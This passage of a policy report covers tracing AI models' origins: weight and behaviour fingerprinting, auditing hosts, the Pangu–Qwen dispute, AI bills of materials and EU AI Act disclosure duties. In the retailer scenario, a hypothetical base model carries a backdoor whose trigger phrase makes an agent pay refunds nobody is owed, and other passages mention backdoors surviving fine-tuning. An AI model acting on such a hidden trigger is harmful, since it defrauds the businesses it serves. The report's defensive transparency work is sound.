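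These error rates are for models, not finished agents. The retailer's agent adds the builder's instructions to every message and may refuse to continue a random piece of text, so the test would probably be less accurate on it unless the builder gave the tester direct access to the model.

Rare knowledge can also reveal a model's origin. Zhang and Goldstein recount a 2024 case in which investigators linked the model Llama3-V to another, MiniCPM, by asking about rare inscriptions in ancient Chinese script. They warn that unrelated models often give nearly identical answers to open-ended questions, so shared answers are weak evidence of a common origin unless few models could have produced them.

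An upstream developer can make its model easier to recognise by planting a pattern in its answers before release. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) reports that one such pattern survived fine-tuning on three instruction datasets almost intact, and survived moderate pruning. But outsiders can't use such a pattern without the developer's help, and it would be a hidden behaviour unless the developer disclosed it.

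### Checking which model a host runs

An agent builder that rents a model may know its name and still not get what it pays for. A host can save money by quantizing the model, which means storing its weights less precisely, or by substituting a cheaper model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, devised a way for customers to check:

1. The builder chooses about 25 prompts typical of its work and collects about ten answers to each from the host.
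2. It collects as many answers, with the same settings, from the genuine weights, which it runs itself or gets a trusted party to run.
3. It compares answers to the same prompt position by position and counts the characters that match. It then averages this similarity within the host's answers (A), within the genuine answers (B) and between the two sets (C). The distance between the sets is A + B − 2C, which should be close to zero if both came from the same model.
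4. It shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates the distance. If the real distance is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the host is not serving the genuine model unaltered.

In simulations with a 5% false-alarm rate, the test detected quantization and watermarking (adding a statistical mark to text, as some hosts do) in a median of 77.4% of trials. It always detected a swap for a different model, except when both models were from the Llama family, where its detection rate was sometimes only about 75%.

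Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services from nine companies that sold access to Llama models in summer 2024, for less than $1 per audit. Eleven services did not match the weights Meta had released. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, chance would produce fewer than one mismatch on average. Perplexity failed every audit, and one of its services differed from the genuine Llama 3 about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

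A host may fail the test because it quantized the weights or made a setup mistake, so a failure does not prove that it swapped the model or meant to deceive anyone. But only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could alter the answers. Liang co-founded one of the nine, Together AI, whose services all passed. He and his colleagues disclose his role and say they shared no results with any host before publication.

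More recently, *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to sell access to well-known models. The models that one service sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini answered sets of mathematics and science questions differently from the official versions, and a separate fingerprinting method gave broadly the same result. According to the study, passing the test does not certify a host, because the result covers only the answers tested.

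If the agent builder has customised the model, the retailer has no genuine weights to compare it with. It can still save a set of answers when it buys the agent and rerun the test against them each month, a use that Gao and colleagues also suggest. A change in the builder's instructions would also make the test fail, so a failure would be a reason to ask the builder what had changed.

In principle, a host could attach to each answer a mathematical proof of which model produced it. But Gao and colleagues cite a system that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image model, which is far too slow for a shopper waiting for a reply.

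### What Cisco and VAIL found in Nvidia's models

In an August 2026 study, Chang and colleagues tested whether fingerprints agree with the public family tree of Nvidia's Nemotron models. Cisco explains in a blog post that these models have documented Qwen, Llama and Nvidia bases, so the researchers knew how the models should rank in similarity to Qwen, with the Qwen-based ones highest.

Cisco's method compares models' weights and had a catalogue of 184 models, while VAIL's compares their behaviour and had a catalogue of 1,159. VAIL's method feeds each model the same text, reads the model's scores for possible next tokens and reduces them to a short list of numbers. An agent's customers do not normally see these scores, so VAIL's method usually needs more access than they have.

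For each Nemotron model, Chang and colleagues counted how many of the most similar models in the catalogue were Qwen models, using the nearest 100 for VAIL and the nearest 15 for Cisco. Qwen models made up 14.9% of VAIL's catalogue but averaged 28.1% of the neighbours of the 27 Qwen-based Nemotron models. The researchers call the ratio of these shares, 28.1 ÷ 14.9 = 1.89, the enrichment. A value of 1 would mean that Qwen models were no more common among the neighbours than in the whole catalogue.

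| Documented base of the Nemotron models | VAIL: models | VAIL: Qwen share of neighbours | VAIL: enrichment | Cisco: models | Cisco: Qwen share of neighbours | Cisco: enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 27 | 28.1% | 1.89 | 22 | 20.9% | 1.74 |
| Nvidia's own | 10 | 20.4% | 1.37 | 9 | 11.9% | 0.99 |
| Llama | 9 | 3.9% | 0.26 | 6 | 0.0% | 0.00 |
| All | 46 | 21.7% | 1.46 | 37 | 15.3% | 1.27 |

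Both methods put the three groups in the documented order. To test whether this could be luck, the researchers shuffled the ancestry labels among the models 100,000 times. Judging by the reported p-values, an order as clear as the real one appeared once with VAIL's data and never with Cisco's. Not all models resemble Qwen this much. In VAIL's catalogue, enrichment was 1.00 for Google's models and 0.15 for Meta's. The figure for all Nemotron models under Cisco's method is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.99 to 1.56.

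Chang and colleagues call these results evidence consistent with the documented lineage, not proof. They took the ancestry labels from published documentation, so their results show that fingerprints match the documentation, but not that fingerprints alone could have revealed the ancestry. Similarity can also come from a shared design, the same training data or a common teacher model. Nvidia has documented using Qwen models to generate training text, which may be why VAIL found even Nvidia's own base models somewhat Qwen-like. Differences between the catalogues or methods could also explain that result.

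Individual models also varied widely around the averages. Under VAIL's method, the Qwen share ranged from 0% to 54% for Qwen-based models and from 1% to 38% for those on Nvidia's own bases. An investigator who found a 25% share in a single unknown model could not tell which group it belonged to. Many of the models are variants from the same series, so the study contains fewer independent cases than the table suggests.

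### Which country a model comes from

A rule based on a model's country of origin needs to define "origin", because companies in different countries may have trained the same weights in turn. Nvidia, an American company, made AceReason-Nemotron-7B by post-training a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek had made that model by training a Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the outputs of DeepSeek's own R1.

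AceReason is American if origin means the publisher's country, but Chinese if it means the country where the weights were first trained, regardless of any further training in California. If the definition also covers the models that supplied training text, some Nemotron models that Nvidia trained from scratch might count as partly Chinese.

Chang and colleagues count a model as descended from another if it was built from the other's weights or formally distilled from it, but not if it was only trained on text the other wrote. That boundary may be hard to apply, because distillation often consists of training on a teacher model's text. The definition based on weights is the easiest of these to check technically, provided an inspector can get the weights.

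### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

A public dispute over fingerprint evidence began in July 2025. Huawei had released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), which claimed that Huawei had built the model by enlarging Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B.

At each layer, Yoon and colleagues measured how widely the weights vary in four parts of a model's attention mechanism, which relates the tokens in a text to one another. This gives each part a curve across the layers. They then calculated how closely two models' curves follow each other, with 1 being a perfect match. For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the four results ranged from 0.867 to 0.973 and averaged 0.927. Most pairs in a comparison of twelve models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The curves also stayed similar in documented cases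 where one model was built from another, including one where Alibaba had enlarged a small Qwen model.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim the next day. The lab said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*, 2025). The Decoder reports that the lab also said it had trained Pangu from scratch on Huawei's own hardware.

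The accusers also pointed to a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's published code, according to Zhang (2025) on the news site TMTPost. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab said it had drawn on other open-source code. The notice suggests that Huawei reused some of Qwen's program code, but a company can do that and still train its own weights.

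HonestAGI's credibility was hard to assess. Zhang reports that the unnamed author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica, although the paper lists six names, and the analysis later disappeared from GitHub. None of this makes the measurements wrong, and anyone who has downloaded both models can repeat them.

The measurements are not conclusive. Yoon and colleagues found scores of up to 0.9 within the Qwen family and attributed them to shared training methods. Pangu scored 0.927, only slightly above a level they consider normal for related projects. They give no false-alarm rate, and their charge that Huawei fabricated its technical report goes well beyond what the curves can show.

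HonestAGI's method is simple, but it scored 99.6% on LeaFBench when Zhang and Goldstein later tested it as a rival to their own. That benchmark lacks enlarged models, however, which is the kind HonestAGI accused Huawei of making. Zhang and Goldstein also included Huawei's Pangu in their own comparison of 25 models and listed it as of "unclear origin", but they say their method is not designed for direct accusations. Huawei could answer the charge more fully by showing an independent examiner its training logs and copies of the weights saved early in training.

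### What happens after heavy training, merging or distillation

Heavy post-training does little to hide a model's origin from someone who has its weights. Zhang and Goldstein report very strong matches even after training on trillions of additional tokens. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) used another weight comparison, in which unrelated models score close to zero, and found that fine-tuned and pruned descendants of GPT-2 models scored at least 0.855. Comparing weights would therefore probably identify the base model even after retraining as heavy as Cursor's. But because matches persist through so much retraining, a buyer can't use one to determine whether a backdoor in the base model still works.

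Fine-tuning more easily disrupts tests based on a model's answers. Nikolić and colleagues warn that heavy fine-tuning can make a derived model differ so much from its parent that their test fails to detect the relationship. Using Model Equality Testing, which is sensitive to far smaller changes, Gao and colleagues detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps. That sensitivity makes the test useful for noticing that a model has changed, but it can't prove that a customised model still descends from Llama.

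Developers can also merge models by combining their weights. They usually merge models that already share a base, in which case a weight comparison should still identify that base. If someone has assembled a model from layers of one or more other models, the investigator has to compare layer by layer. Zhang and Goldstein did this for SOLAR-10.7B and correctly found that the developers had joined Mistral 7B's first 24 layers to its last 24. *modelDNA* (2026) proposes a method for working out what went into a merged model from samples of its weights. Nikolić and colleagues' test identifies at most one parent, so it could miss the others.

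Comparing weights won't identify the teacher of a distilled model if the student did not start from the teacher's weights. An inspector who compared the weights of DeepSeek's R1-distill-llama-70B, for example, would trace it to Llama and not to R1. In *Training Leaves Traces*, students agreed with their teachers slightly more often after distillation, but their ancestry score was only about 0.002. Similar answers might point to the teacher, but they couldn't show whether the student's developer had copied the teacher's weights or trained on its outputs. To prove unauthorised distillation, an American developer would do better to rely on its own records of who collected the outputs.

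### What a buyer or a court could rely on

Chang and colleagues call two models related only if there is official documentation that names the parent model and how the other was derived from it, verification against saved weights, or an authoritative third-party analysis. They do not accept a similarity score, a shared vocabulary or a similar name as sufficient.

A court could use a similar method if a buyer claimed that a seller had lied about its base model. It could order the seller to give the weights to an independent expert, who would compare them with those of the suspected parent and several unrelated models. Even a p-value of 10^−20,806 would show only that a match was not due to chance. The expert would also have to confirm, for instance with cryptographic hashes, that the weights supplied were the ones used in the product. Training logs and dated copies of the weights could show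 which model came first. Finding no match would be good evidence against ordinary fine-tuning but would not rule out distillation.

A buyer without access to the weights has weaker evidence, though it may be enough to justify questions. Techzine reports that companies can ask a seller for the base checkpoint, the method of derivation, the training datasets and any teacher models used for distillation. If the agent builder tells the retailer in writing that it used a particular version of Qwen, a tester can check that one claim. Nikolić and colleagues found this much more reliable than searching for an unknown parent model.

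## What a disclosure record should contain

Agent builders can put their written claims about a base model in a bill of materials, which software companies already use to list the components of their programs. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) compares one to a list of ingredients. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency (a different body from CAISI, which tests models), wrote the guidance with agencies from 13 other countries.

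An agent's record has to cover more than the model. Truong-Le and colleagues list skills, plugins, tool servers, prompts and configuration files among the parts that can bring malicious content into an agent from outside. In *Driving AI Transparency*, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) propose combining the list of models and datasets with a full bill of materials for the surrounding software, including whatever connects the model to its tools. Friedman led the US government's work on software bills of materials, so he has a stake in the idea. But he and Leiserson acknowledge that a record can show what a system contains but not how it behaves at a given moment.

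### How the formats record a parent model

Most companies that exchange bills of materials use one of two file formats, SPDX or CycloneDX. Software can read both, so a buyer can search thousands of records at once.

CycloneDX has a component type called "machine-learning-model". A builder can attach a model card, a short document on the model's purpose, training and limits, and can name the model's ancestors in a section called "pedigree". The AI profile in SPDX 3.0 treats a model as a software package with extra fields. Labelled links such as "trained on" and "descendant of" connect the model to its datasets and its parent.

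These formats let a builder name the parent model, but they do not specify which facts every record must include. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) tried to define those facts with a list of about 50 elements in seven groups, covering the record itself, the system as a whole, its models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. For each model, a builder would give the name, version, producer, licence, training methods and a hash of the weights, among other things.

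In this list, the parent model belongs under "model description", along with the model's capabilities and weaknesses, and has no element of its own. A builder could easily leave the parent out of the description, and software can search a separate field more reliably than a paragraph. Friedman and Leiserson propose separate fields for a model's supplier, origin and lineage. A builder that downloaded Qwen from Hugging Face and fine-tuned it would list Hugging Face as the supplier of the download, Alibaba as its origin, and Qwen as the lineage of the finished model.

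The two sets of government guidance also differ on how many producers a component can have. CISA wants exactly one, whereas the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group allows several, including the companies that did the pretraining and the fine-tuning. Under CISA's rule, Cursor would be the only producer of Composer 2, and Moonshot would appear only if Cursor listed the base model, Kimi K2.5, as a separate component.

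CISA defines a dependency as something another component needs to operate. A fine-tuned model runs without its parent, so a builder following this definition literally could leave the parent out of the record. The G7 definition also covers a component "largely derived from" another, which suits models better. CISA's guidance is for software in general and refers readers to the G7 list for AI.

Friedman and Leiserson have broader complaints about the G7 list. Its elements are described as "minimum" but also "not mandatory", so the list sets no actual minimum. Some elements, such as "security controls", are so open-ended that two companies might fill them in quite differently. They suggest starting with a shorter list of facts that suppliers can usually obtain. They would leave a dataset's country of origin for later, because many datasets combine material from several countries.

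The G7 list does not include how much a system may decide by itself, which is its most serious gap for an agent that pays refunds. The working group considered adding this element and thought it could help in judging the damage from a compromise, but left it out, noting that countries may deal with the matter differently, for instance through safety requirements.

### What a signature on the weights proves

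An intruder who replaces a model file on a download page may also be able to replace the published hash, so the two would still match. A digital signature protects against this. The developer signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

If the signature is valid, the file is exactly the one the holder of the secret key signed. To conclude that it came from the developer, the builder also has to know that the public key is the developer's and that nobody has stolen the secret key.

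None of this shows that the model behaves well. A signature guards only against someone changing the weights after the developer signed them. It is still valid if the developer planted a backdoor before signing, or if the model learned one from poisoned web pages without the developer noticing.

The developer's signature also stops applying once the contractor fine-tunes the model, because the new weights have a new hash. The contractor can sign the finished model, along with a statement naming the base it used. That signature shows who made the statement, but it doesn't show that the statement is true or which file the host loads. Comparing the finished model's weights with those of the named base would usually expose a false statement.

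CISA also recommends signing the bill of materials. The signature assures the retailer that nobody has altered the record since its author signed it. CISA treats the accuracy and completeness of the contents as a separate problem that its guidance does not cover.

### Six kinds of supply-chain information

Chang and colleagues, the Cisco and VAIL researchers, divide the facts about a model's supply chain into six categories:

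- Organisational attribution covers the companies that develop, release, license or distribute the model.
- Model-weight provenance covers the earlier models its weights came from and each step that changed them, such as fine-tuning, merging or pruning.
- Data provenance covers the sources of the training and test data and what people did to that data.
- Model-mediated training influence covers other models that wrote training text, labelled examples or scored answers.
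- Operational control covers the companies that host the model, update it or keep technical authority over it.
- Behavioural characteristics cover what testers observe the model doing, including similarities to other models.

Keeping the categories separate stops a company from answering a question about one with information about another, as Airbnb did when it responded to questions about Chinese models by pointing to its American hosting providers. The fourth category covers models like R1-distill-llama-70B, whose teacher, R1, would not appear in a record that listed only the weights.

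The G7 list covers most of this, but it has no element for recording who can change a product after the sale. The bill of materials that Chang and colleagues suggest would list those parties, along with teacher models, models that scored answers during training, and outside training services.

The origin of a set of weights never changes, but an agent builder can switch hosts or rewrite the agent's instructions in an afternoon, so those parts of the record can quickly go out of date. CISA recommends a new record for every version or update. It acknowledges that online services change often enough for this to overwhelm both providers and customers, and suggests letting customers' software request the current details instead. If a marketplace chooses a host for each message, the builder would have to list every host it allows.

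### A complete record for the retailer's agent

The table below shows what the furniture retailer's agent builder might write. The companies, models and figures are invented. The last column shows who needs each entry.

| Field | Entry | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Shop agent 4.2, in use since 18 August 2026. Record updated 3 November | Everyone |
| Base model | Alder-32B, version 2.1, from Northlake Labs, with the hash of the downloaded files | Everyone |
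| Base model's ancestors | None, according to Northlake. Nobody else has checked | Everyone |
| Derivation steps | In June, the contractor fine-tuned all the weights on 12,000 conversations. In July, it used reinforcement learning on 3,000 simulated ones | Customer, auditor, regulator |
| Finished model | Hash of the final weights and the contractor's signature | Auditor, regulator |
| Datasets | Post-training: the retailer's conversations from 2023 to 2025, which contain names and addresses. Pretraining: Northlake withholds this | Customer, auditor, regulator |
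| Teacher models | Post-training: Alder-70B wrote 2,000 sample replies. Base model: unknown. The builder asked Northlake on 12 May and got no answer | Customer, auditor, regulator |
| Host | A named cloud company in Frankfurt, which keeps no copies of messages | Everyone |
| Who can change it | The builder can change the instructions, tools and model. The host can change the software that runs the model. Northlake can change nothing | Customer, auditor, regulator |
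| Tools and limits | The agent can look up orders, email the address on the order, and pay refunds of up to $50 without approval | Customer, auditor, regulator |
| Tests | 30,000 simulated conversations, 1,000 hijacking attempts and a scan for triggers, with dates, testers and results | Customer, auditor, regulator |
| Known hidden behaviour | In September, the agent revealed another customer's order in 2 of 30,000 test conversations. After a fix, it did so in none of a further 30,000. No known backdoor | Everyone |
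| Contact | An address for reporting faults | Everyone |

The public needs the fewest entries. Shoppers may want to know where their messages go, and researchers need to know which products use a faulty model. Publishing the hash of the base model reveals nothing secret, since anyone can download the files. But the refund limit should stay out of the public version, because a thief could use it to keep each request below the amount that needs approval. A builder should also fix a fault before publishing the details, so that attackers can't use them.

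The retailer needs nearly everything else, because it decides what the agent may do. The September finding, for example, would help it decide whether to let the agent send email. Finding no mistakes in 30,000 means the true rate is probably below about one in 10,000. If the agent handles 2,000 conversations a day, it could still make as many as six mistakes a month.

An auditor needs the full record and access to what it describes, including the weights, the training conversations and the test logs. Without the weights, the auditor can't confirm that the hash in the record belongs to the model in use.

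A regulator needs fewer details about each product, but they must be the same for every product and searchable by software. The regulator could then list every agent built on Alder-32B within minutes. It could hold only the base model's name for each product and request the rest when something goes wrong.

### When someone finds a flaw in the base model

Suppose that in mid-November, researchers discover that Alder-32B version 2.1 requests refunds nobody is owed when a message contains a certain phrase. They publish the model's name and hash, and give the phrase privately to companies that use the model. The retailer has five agents from five sellers, and an employee searches their disclosure records that morning.

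- The shop agent's record lists version 2.1 as its base. She turns off automatic refunds, so a person has to approve each one.
- A stock-ordering agent has a different base, but its record lists Alder-32B as a teacher. She asks the seller to test it.
- Two other agents have unrelated bases and complete lineages. She leaves them running.
- The fifth record gives the base model as unknown. She limits that agent's tools until its seller finds out more.

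Knowing which two agents to leave alone is as valuable as knowing which to restrict. CISA says that if the record doesn't list a faulty component, a buyer should be able to conclude that the flaw doesn't affect its product. With models, this works only if the record lists every ancestor, since Alder-32B could be a listed model's grandparent.

The employee still doesn't know whether the flaw survived the contractor's post-training. The builder puts the phrase into 3,000 test conversations, and the agent requests an unjustified refund in 240 of them, or 8%. In ordinary software, a supplier can issue an advisory stating whether a flaw affects its product and whether a fix is coming. CISA recommends matching these advisories to bills of materials. The builder could send its customers the same kind of advisory with its test result.

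The record also helps the retailer work out its losses. Version 4.2 went into use on 18 August, so the employee searches the conversations since then for the phrase and finds it in 31 of them. Automatic refunds are limited to $50, so the retailer has lost at most $1,550.

Without these records, the employee reads the same news but can't tell whether any of the five agents uses Alder-32B, so she writes to all five sellers. The shop agent's builder has to ask its contractor, which takes ten days to reply. If a thief who knows the phrase sends 1,000 messages a day, and the agent pays $50 in 8% of those conversations, the retailer loses $4,000 a day, or $40,000 by the time the contractor answers. The retailer could avoid this by turning off all five agents on the first morning, but it would also lose the use of agents that have nothing wrong with them.

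Governments give faster response as a main reason for these records, as ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, does in its notice *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026). The example supports that claim, but only after someone has found and announced the flaw. When the agent went into use in August, the same record would have given the retailer no information about the phrase.

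### How complete real documentation is

Few builders could fill in every row of the table today, largely because upstream developers publish so little. Friedman and Leiserson write that many of the largest commercial developers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets. The entries on datasets and teacher models would therefore often be missing for the models that companies use most.

Chang and colleagues also say that developers' disclosures about upstream resources are incomplete and uneven. They cite the first Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored developers on how much they revealed about their models. That index dates from 2023, so it is weak evidence of what developers disclose now.

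Nvidia's Nemotron models show that a large company can document its base models. But Chang and colleagues chose that family partly because Nvidia had documented several different bases, so the family is probably better documented than average. They also warn that such documentation may be incomplete, ambiguous or wrong.

The companies between the developer and the customer have sometimes disclosed less. Cursor was silent about Kimi K2.5, and the Llama hosts that Gao and colleagues tested disclosed little. In both cases, the companies could have supplied the missing facts without the upstream developer's help.

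Use of full bills of materials for AI is at an early stage. Friedman and Leiserson know of several companies that sell tools for making them, and of at least two open-source projects. More than one major contractor has told them it already keeps such records internally. These are the companies' own claims, and a record that stays inside the company doesn't help the retailer search for Alder-32B.

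### When the supplier has not told the builder

Agent builders can't disclose what their suppliers never told them. This includes the pretraining data and often the teacher models. A builder that rents a closed model also can't hash the weights, because it never receives the file.

Government guidance from CISA asks whoever writes a record to state, for each missing fact, whether they don't know it or are withholding it. The 2021 version had a single category of "known unknowns", which CISA split after organisations complained that it was ambiguous. CISA also wants customers to have a way to ask about withheld security information. For trade secrets, Friedman and Leiserson would similarly keep the field in the standard and mark it as unknown, partly because a visible gap may encourage suppliers to disclose more.

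A disclosure record is useful to the retailer even if it honestly lists the base model as "unknown". If two agents work equally well and only one has a documented base model, the retailer can choose that one. If it needs the undocumented agent, it can give that agent a lower refund limit. During the Alder-32B incident, the employee knew to restrict the fifth agent, instead of assuming it was safe, because its base model was listed as "unknown".

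A builder that never asks its supplier about teacher models can truthfully write "unknown" every time. A record should therefore also show whom the builder asked and when, as the entry about Northlake does, so that the retailer can see whether the builder tried to find out.

The objection is much weaker for the base model, since a builder that downloaded one can compute the file's hash in minutes. A builder that rents one knows what name and version it ordered, even if it can't confirm that the host supplies that model. If a contractor chose the model, the builder can require its name as a condition of payment. The builder may have to leave the rows on pretraining data and teacher models blank, but it can nearly always fill in the base model row, which the employee searched first in November.

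## What statutes require the builder of an agent to disclose

An agent builder can nearly always name its base model, but few laws require it to tell its customers. Neither the European Union nor the United States gives a business that buys an agent a general right to know which base model it uses. Most existing disclosure duties require a supplier to inform another supplier or a regulator.

| Law | Who owes the duty | To whom | From when | Base model's name | Hidden behaviour |
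|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53, documentation | Upstream developers, with an open-source exemption | Agent builders, and regulators on request | 2 August 2025 | No entry for a parent model | Known limitations, in general terms |
| EU AI Act, Article 53, training summary | Upstream developers and heavy modifiers | The public | 2 August 2025 | Yes, for a heavily modified model | No |
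| EU AI Act, Article 25 | Suppliers of high-risk systems | The company responsible for the system | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | If needed for compliance | If needed for compliance |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software products | Regulators, and users after an attack | 11 September 2026 for reports, 11 December 2027 for the rest | Probably, in a list that can stay private | Flaws that attackers exploit |
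| EU Product Liability Directive | Makers of defective products | Injured people, through a court | Products marketed after 9 December 2026 | If a court orders it | If it causes certain kinds of harm |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Most sellers | Customers | In force | Only where silence would mislead | Only where silence would mislead |
| California's AB 2013 | Companies that make or substantially modify generative AI | The public | 1 January 2026 | No | No |
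| China's 2024 notice on registered models | Apps offered to the public | The public | April 2024 | Yes, for a registered model | No |

### What upstream developers must tell agent builders

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has separate rules for AI models and for the systems that companies build with them. A company that develops a model or system and markets it under its own name is its "provider". The Act's scope clause, reprinted in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires American and Chinese providers to comply when they sell in the EU.

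Article 53 applies to providers of general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Most base models that companies use for agents would qualify.

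The text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page requires the provider of a model to give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

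The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, release date, architecture, number of parameters and licence, and the type and provenance of its training data. The list has no entry for a parent model. A company could secretly derive a model from Alder-32B, the invented base model in the retailer's record, license it to an agent builder under a new name, and supply every item on the list without mentioning Alder.

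The list has no entry for hidden behaviour either, but the documentation must also give the builder a "good understanding" of the model's capabilities and limitations. A developer that knows its model sometimes puts one customer's address in a reply to another could hardly meet that standard without disclosing this, but one that has never looked for such a fault has nothing to report. The duty leaves trade secrets protected, which gives a reluctant developer an argument for withholding details.

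If the documentation is inadequate, the agent builder can complain to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The furniture retailer gets none of this documentation, because only the company that builds the model into a system is entitled to it. Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with certain AI systems, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. The retailer's shoppers can therefore learn that they are writing to a machine, but not which model it runs on.

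### The exemption for open-source models

A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence does not have to give builders or regulators the Article 53 documentation if it meets the European Commission's conditions. Anyone must be able to use, change and redistribute the model without paying, and the developer must publish the model's weights, architecture and information on how to use it.

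The exemption is based on the idea that an open release is already transparent. This is partly true of the retailer's base model. An auditor with the weights can examine it more thoroughly than a closed model. The published information must also cover the model's limitations, so the developer may still have to disclose a fault it knows about. But the Commission accepts that an open release may include little information about training data, so developers of exempt models must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content.

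The exemption also removes the duty to appoint a representative in the EU. A company that builds an agent for a Lisbon shop on an exempt Chinese model may have nobody in Europe to contact about a fault.

Some models that people call open would not qualify for the exemption. To qualify, a developer can ask users for credit in the licence, but can't forbid commercial use or require large companies to obtain a separate licence. Models under the recent Chinese licences that make large commercial users negotiate separate terms would therefore lose the exemption. A developer also loses the exemption if people can use the model only through the developer's own paid hosting service.

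The exemption for openly licensed models does not cover those with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Providers of these models must supply the documentation, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. The evaluation requirement is the closest thing in the Act to a duty to look for unknown faults in a base model, but it concerns dangers on the scale of the whole EU market, so the evaluations might never test how a refund agent handles addresses.

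### When a modifier becomes a provider

An agent builder that changes a base model enough becomes the provider of a new one under the EU's AI Act. The Act does not define "enough", but the Commission proposes in its guidelines that a builder normally becomes a provider if its own training used more than one third of the compute that went into the original model. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

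Cursor's Composer 2 passes the test easily if Lee Robinson's public figure is right. He put the base's share of the total at about a quarter, in a post that Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, reproduces. The calculation is short:

1. Call the base model's compute B. The threshold is then B ÷ 3.
2. If B is a quarter of the total, the total is 4B and Cursor's share is 3B.
3. Dividing 3B by B ÷ 3 gives 9, so Cursor used nine times the threshold.

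Cursor says its additional training accounted for 85% of the compute used for the later Composer 2.5. That is about 5.7 times the base model's 15%, or 17 times the threshold of one third of the base model's compute. A modifier exceeds that threshold when it supplies more than a quarter of the total compute.

The result depends on four assumptions:

- Robinson's fraction is roughly correct and covers all of Moonshot's training. Cursor would still be over the threshold if the base had supplied 70% of the total.
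- Enough of Cursor's compute counts. For a model without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to changing the weights. Reinforcement learning also spends a great deal on generating attempts, which might not count. But Cursor would cross the threshold if just over one ninth of its compute counted.
- Cursor did the training on its own account. Moonshot's statement, which Willison reproduces, credits "Cursor's continued pretraining & high-compute RL training". The Commission also considers who controls the weights, and Cursor trained on a platform run by Fireworks AI.
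- Cursor offers the model in the EU. Building a model into one's own product and selling that product there is enough.

If all four hold, Cursor must make the same kinds of disclosure as any other provider, but only for what it added. It must keep technical documentation for regulators, inform any company that builds on Composer 2, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Since the weights are private, it can't use the open-source exemption. As an American company, it also needs a representative in the EU.

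The training summary matters most to outsiders because it is public. In its template for the summary, the Commission asks a provider that has modified an earlier general-purpose model to name that model. On this reading, European law already required Cursor to publish the name Kimi K2.5 when it launched Composer 2 in March 2026, although the Commission could not impose fines until August. A court might reject the one-third test or one of the assumptions, so this doesn't prove a breach.

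Composer 2 may also have systemic risk. The Commission offers a rough formula for training compute, 6 × parameters × training tokens. The formula is meant for models that use all their parameters on every token. Kimi K2.5 uses about 32 billion of its trillion, so 32 billion is the appropriate parameter count. Digital Applied reports that Moonshot trained the earlier Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for K2, and K2.5 had further training.

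A company that starts from existing weights must count the compute used to produce them when it checks for systemic risk. Four times 3 × 10^24 is about 1.2 × 10^25, just over the threshold, and the same method gives about 2 × 10^25 for Composer 2.5. These estimates are rough, but a company in this position would have good reason to consult the Commission. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition for systemic risk.

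The contractor that adapted the retailer's model used far less compute than the one-third threshold. Suppose Northlake trained Alder-32B on 10 trillion tokens, and the contractor's 12,000 conversations averaged 1,000 tokens each. Training the base would have taken about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP and the fine-tuning about 2.3 × 10^18, which is roughly 1/280,000 of the threshold. The contractor's short run of reinforcement learning would not close that gap. The European Commission says in its *General FAQ* that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

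A modifier that doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it uses a fixed threshold instead. For a base model without systemic risk, that threshold is a third of 10^23 FLOP, about 19 times lower than the one based on Alder's actual compute. A builder planning heavy training therefore has a reason to ask its supplier how much compute the base model used.

The one-third rule is a sensible test of who has made a new model, but a poor test of whose customers need the base model's name. Under the rule, Cursor must publish the name and the contractor need not. Yet experiments have shown hidden behaviour surviving small amounts of further training like the contractor's, while nobody has tested training as heavy as Cursor's.

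A builder that trains nothing can acquire the duties in one way. If the upstream developer has clearly excluded its model from the EU market, and the builder sells an agent there that contains it, the Commission treats the builder as the model's provider.

### High-risk systems and their suppliers

The AI Act's strictest rules cover high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. An agent that only answers shoppers' questions and pays refunds would not normally count as high-risk.

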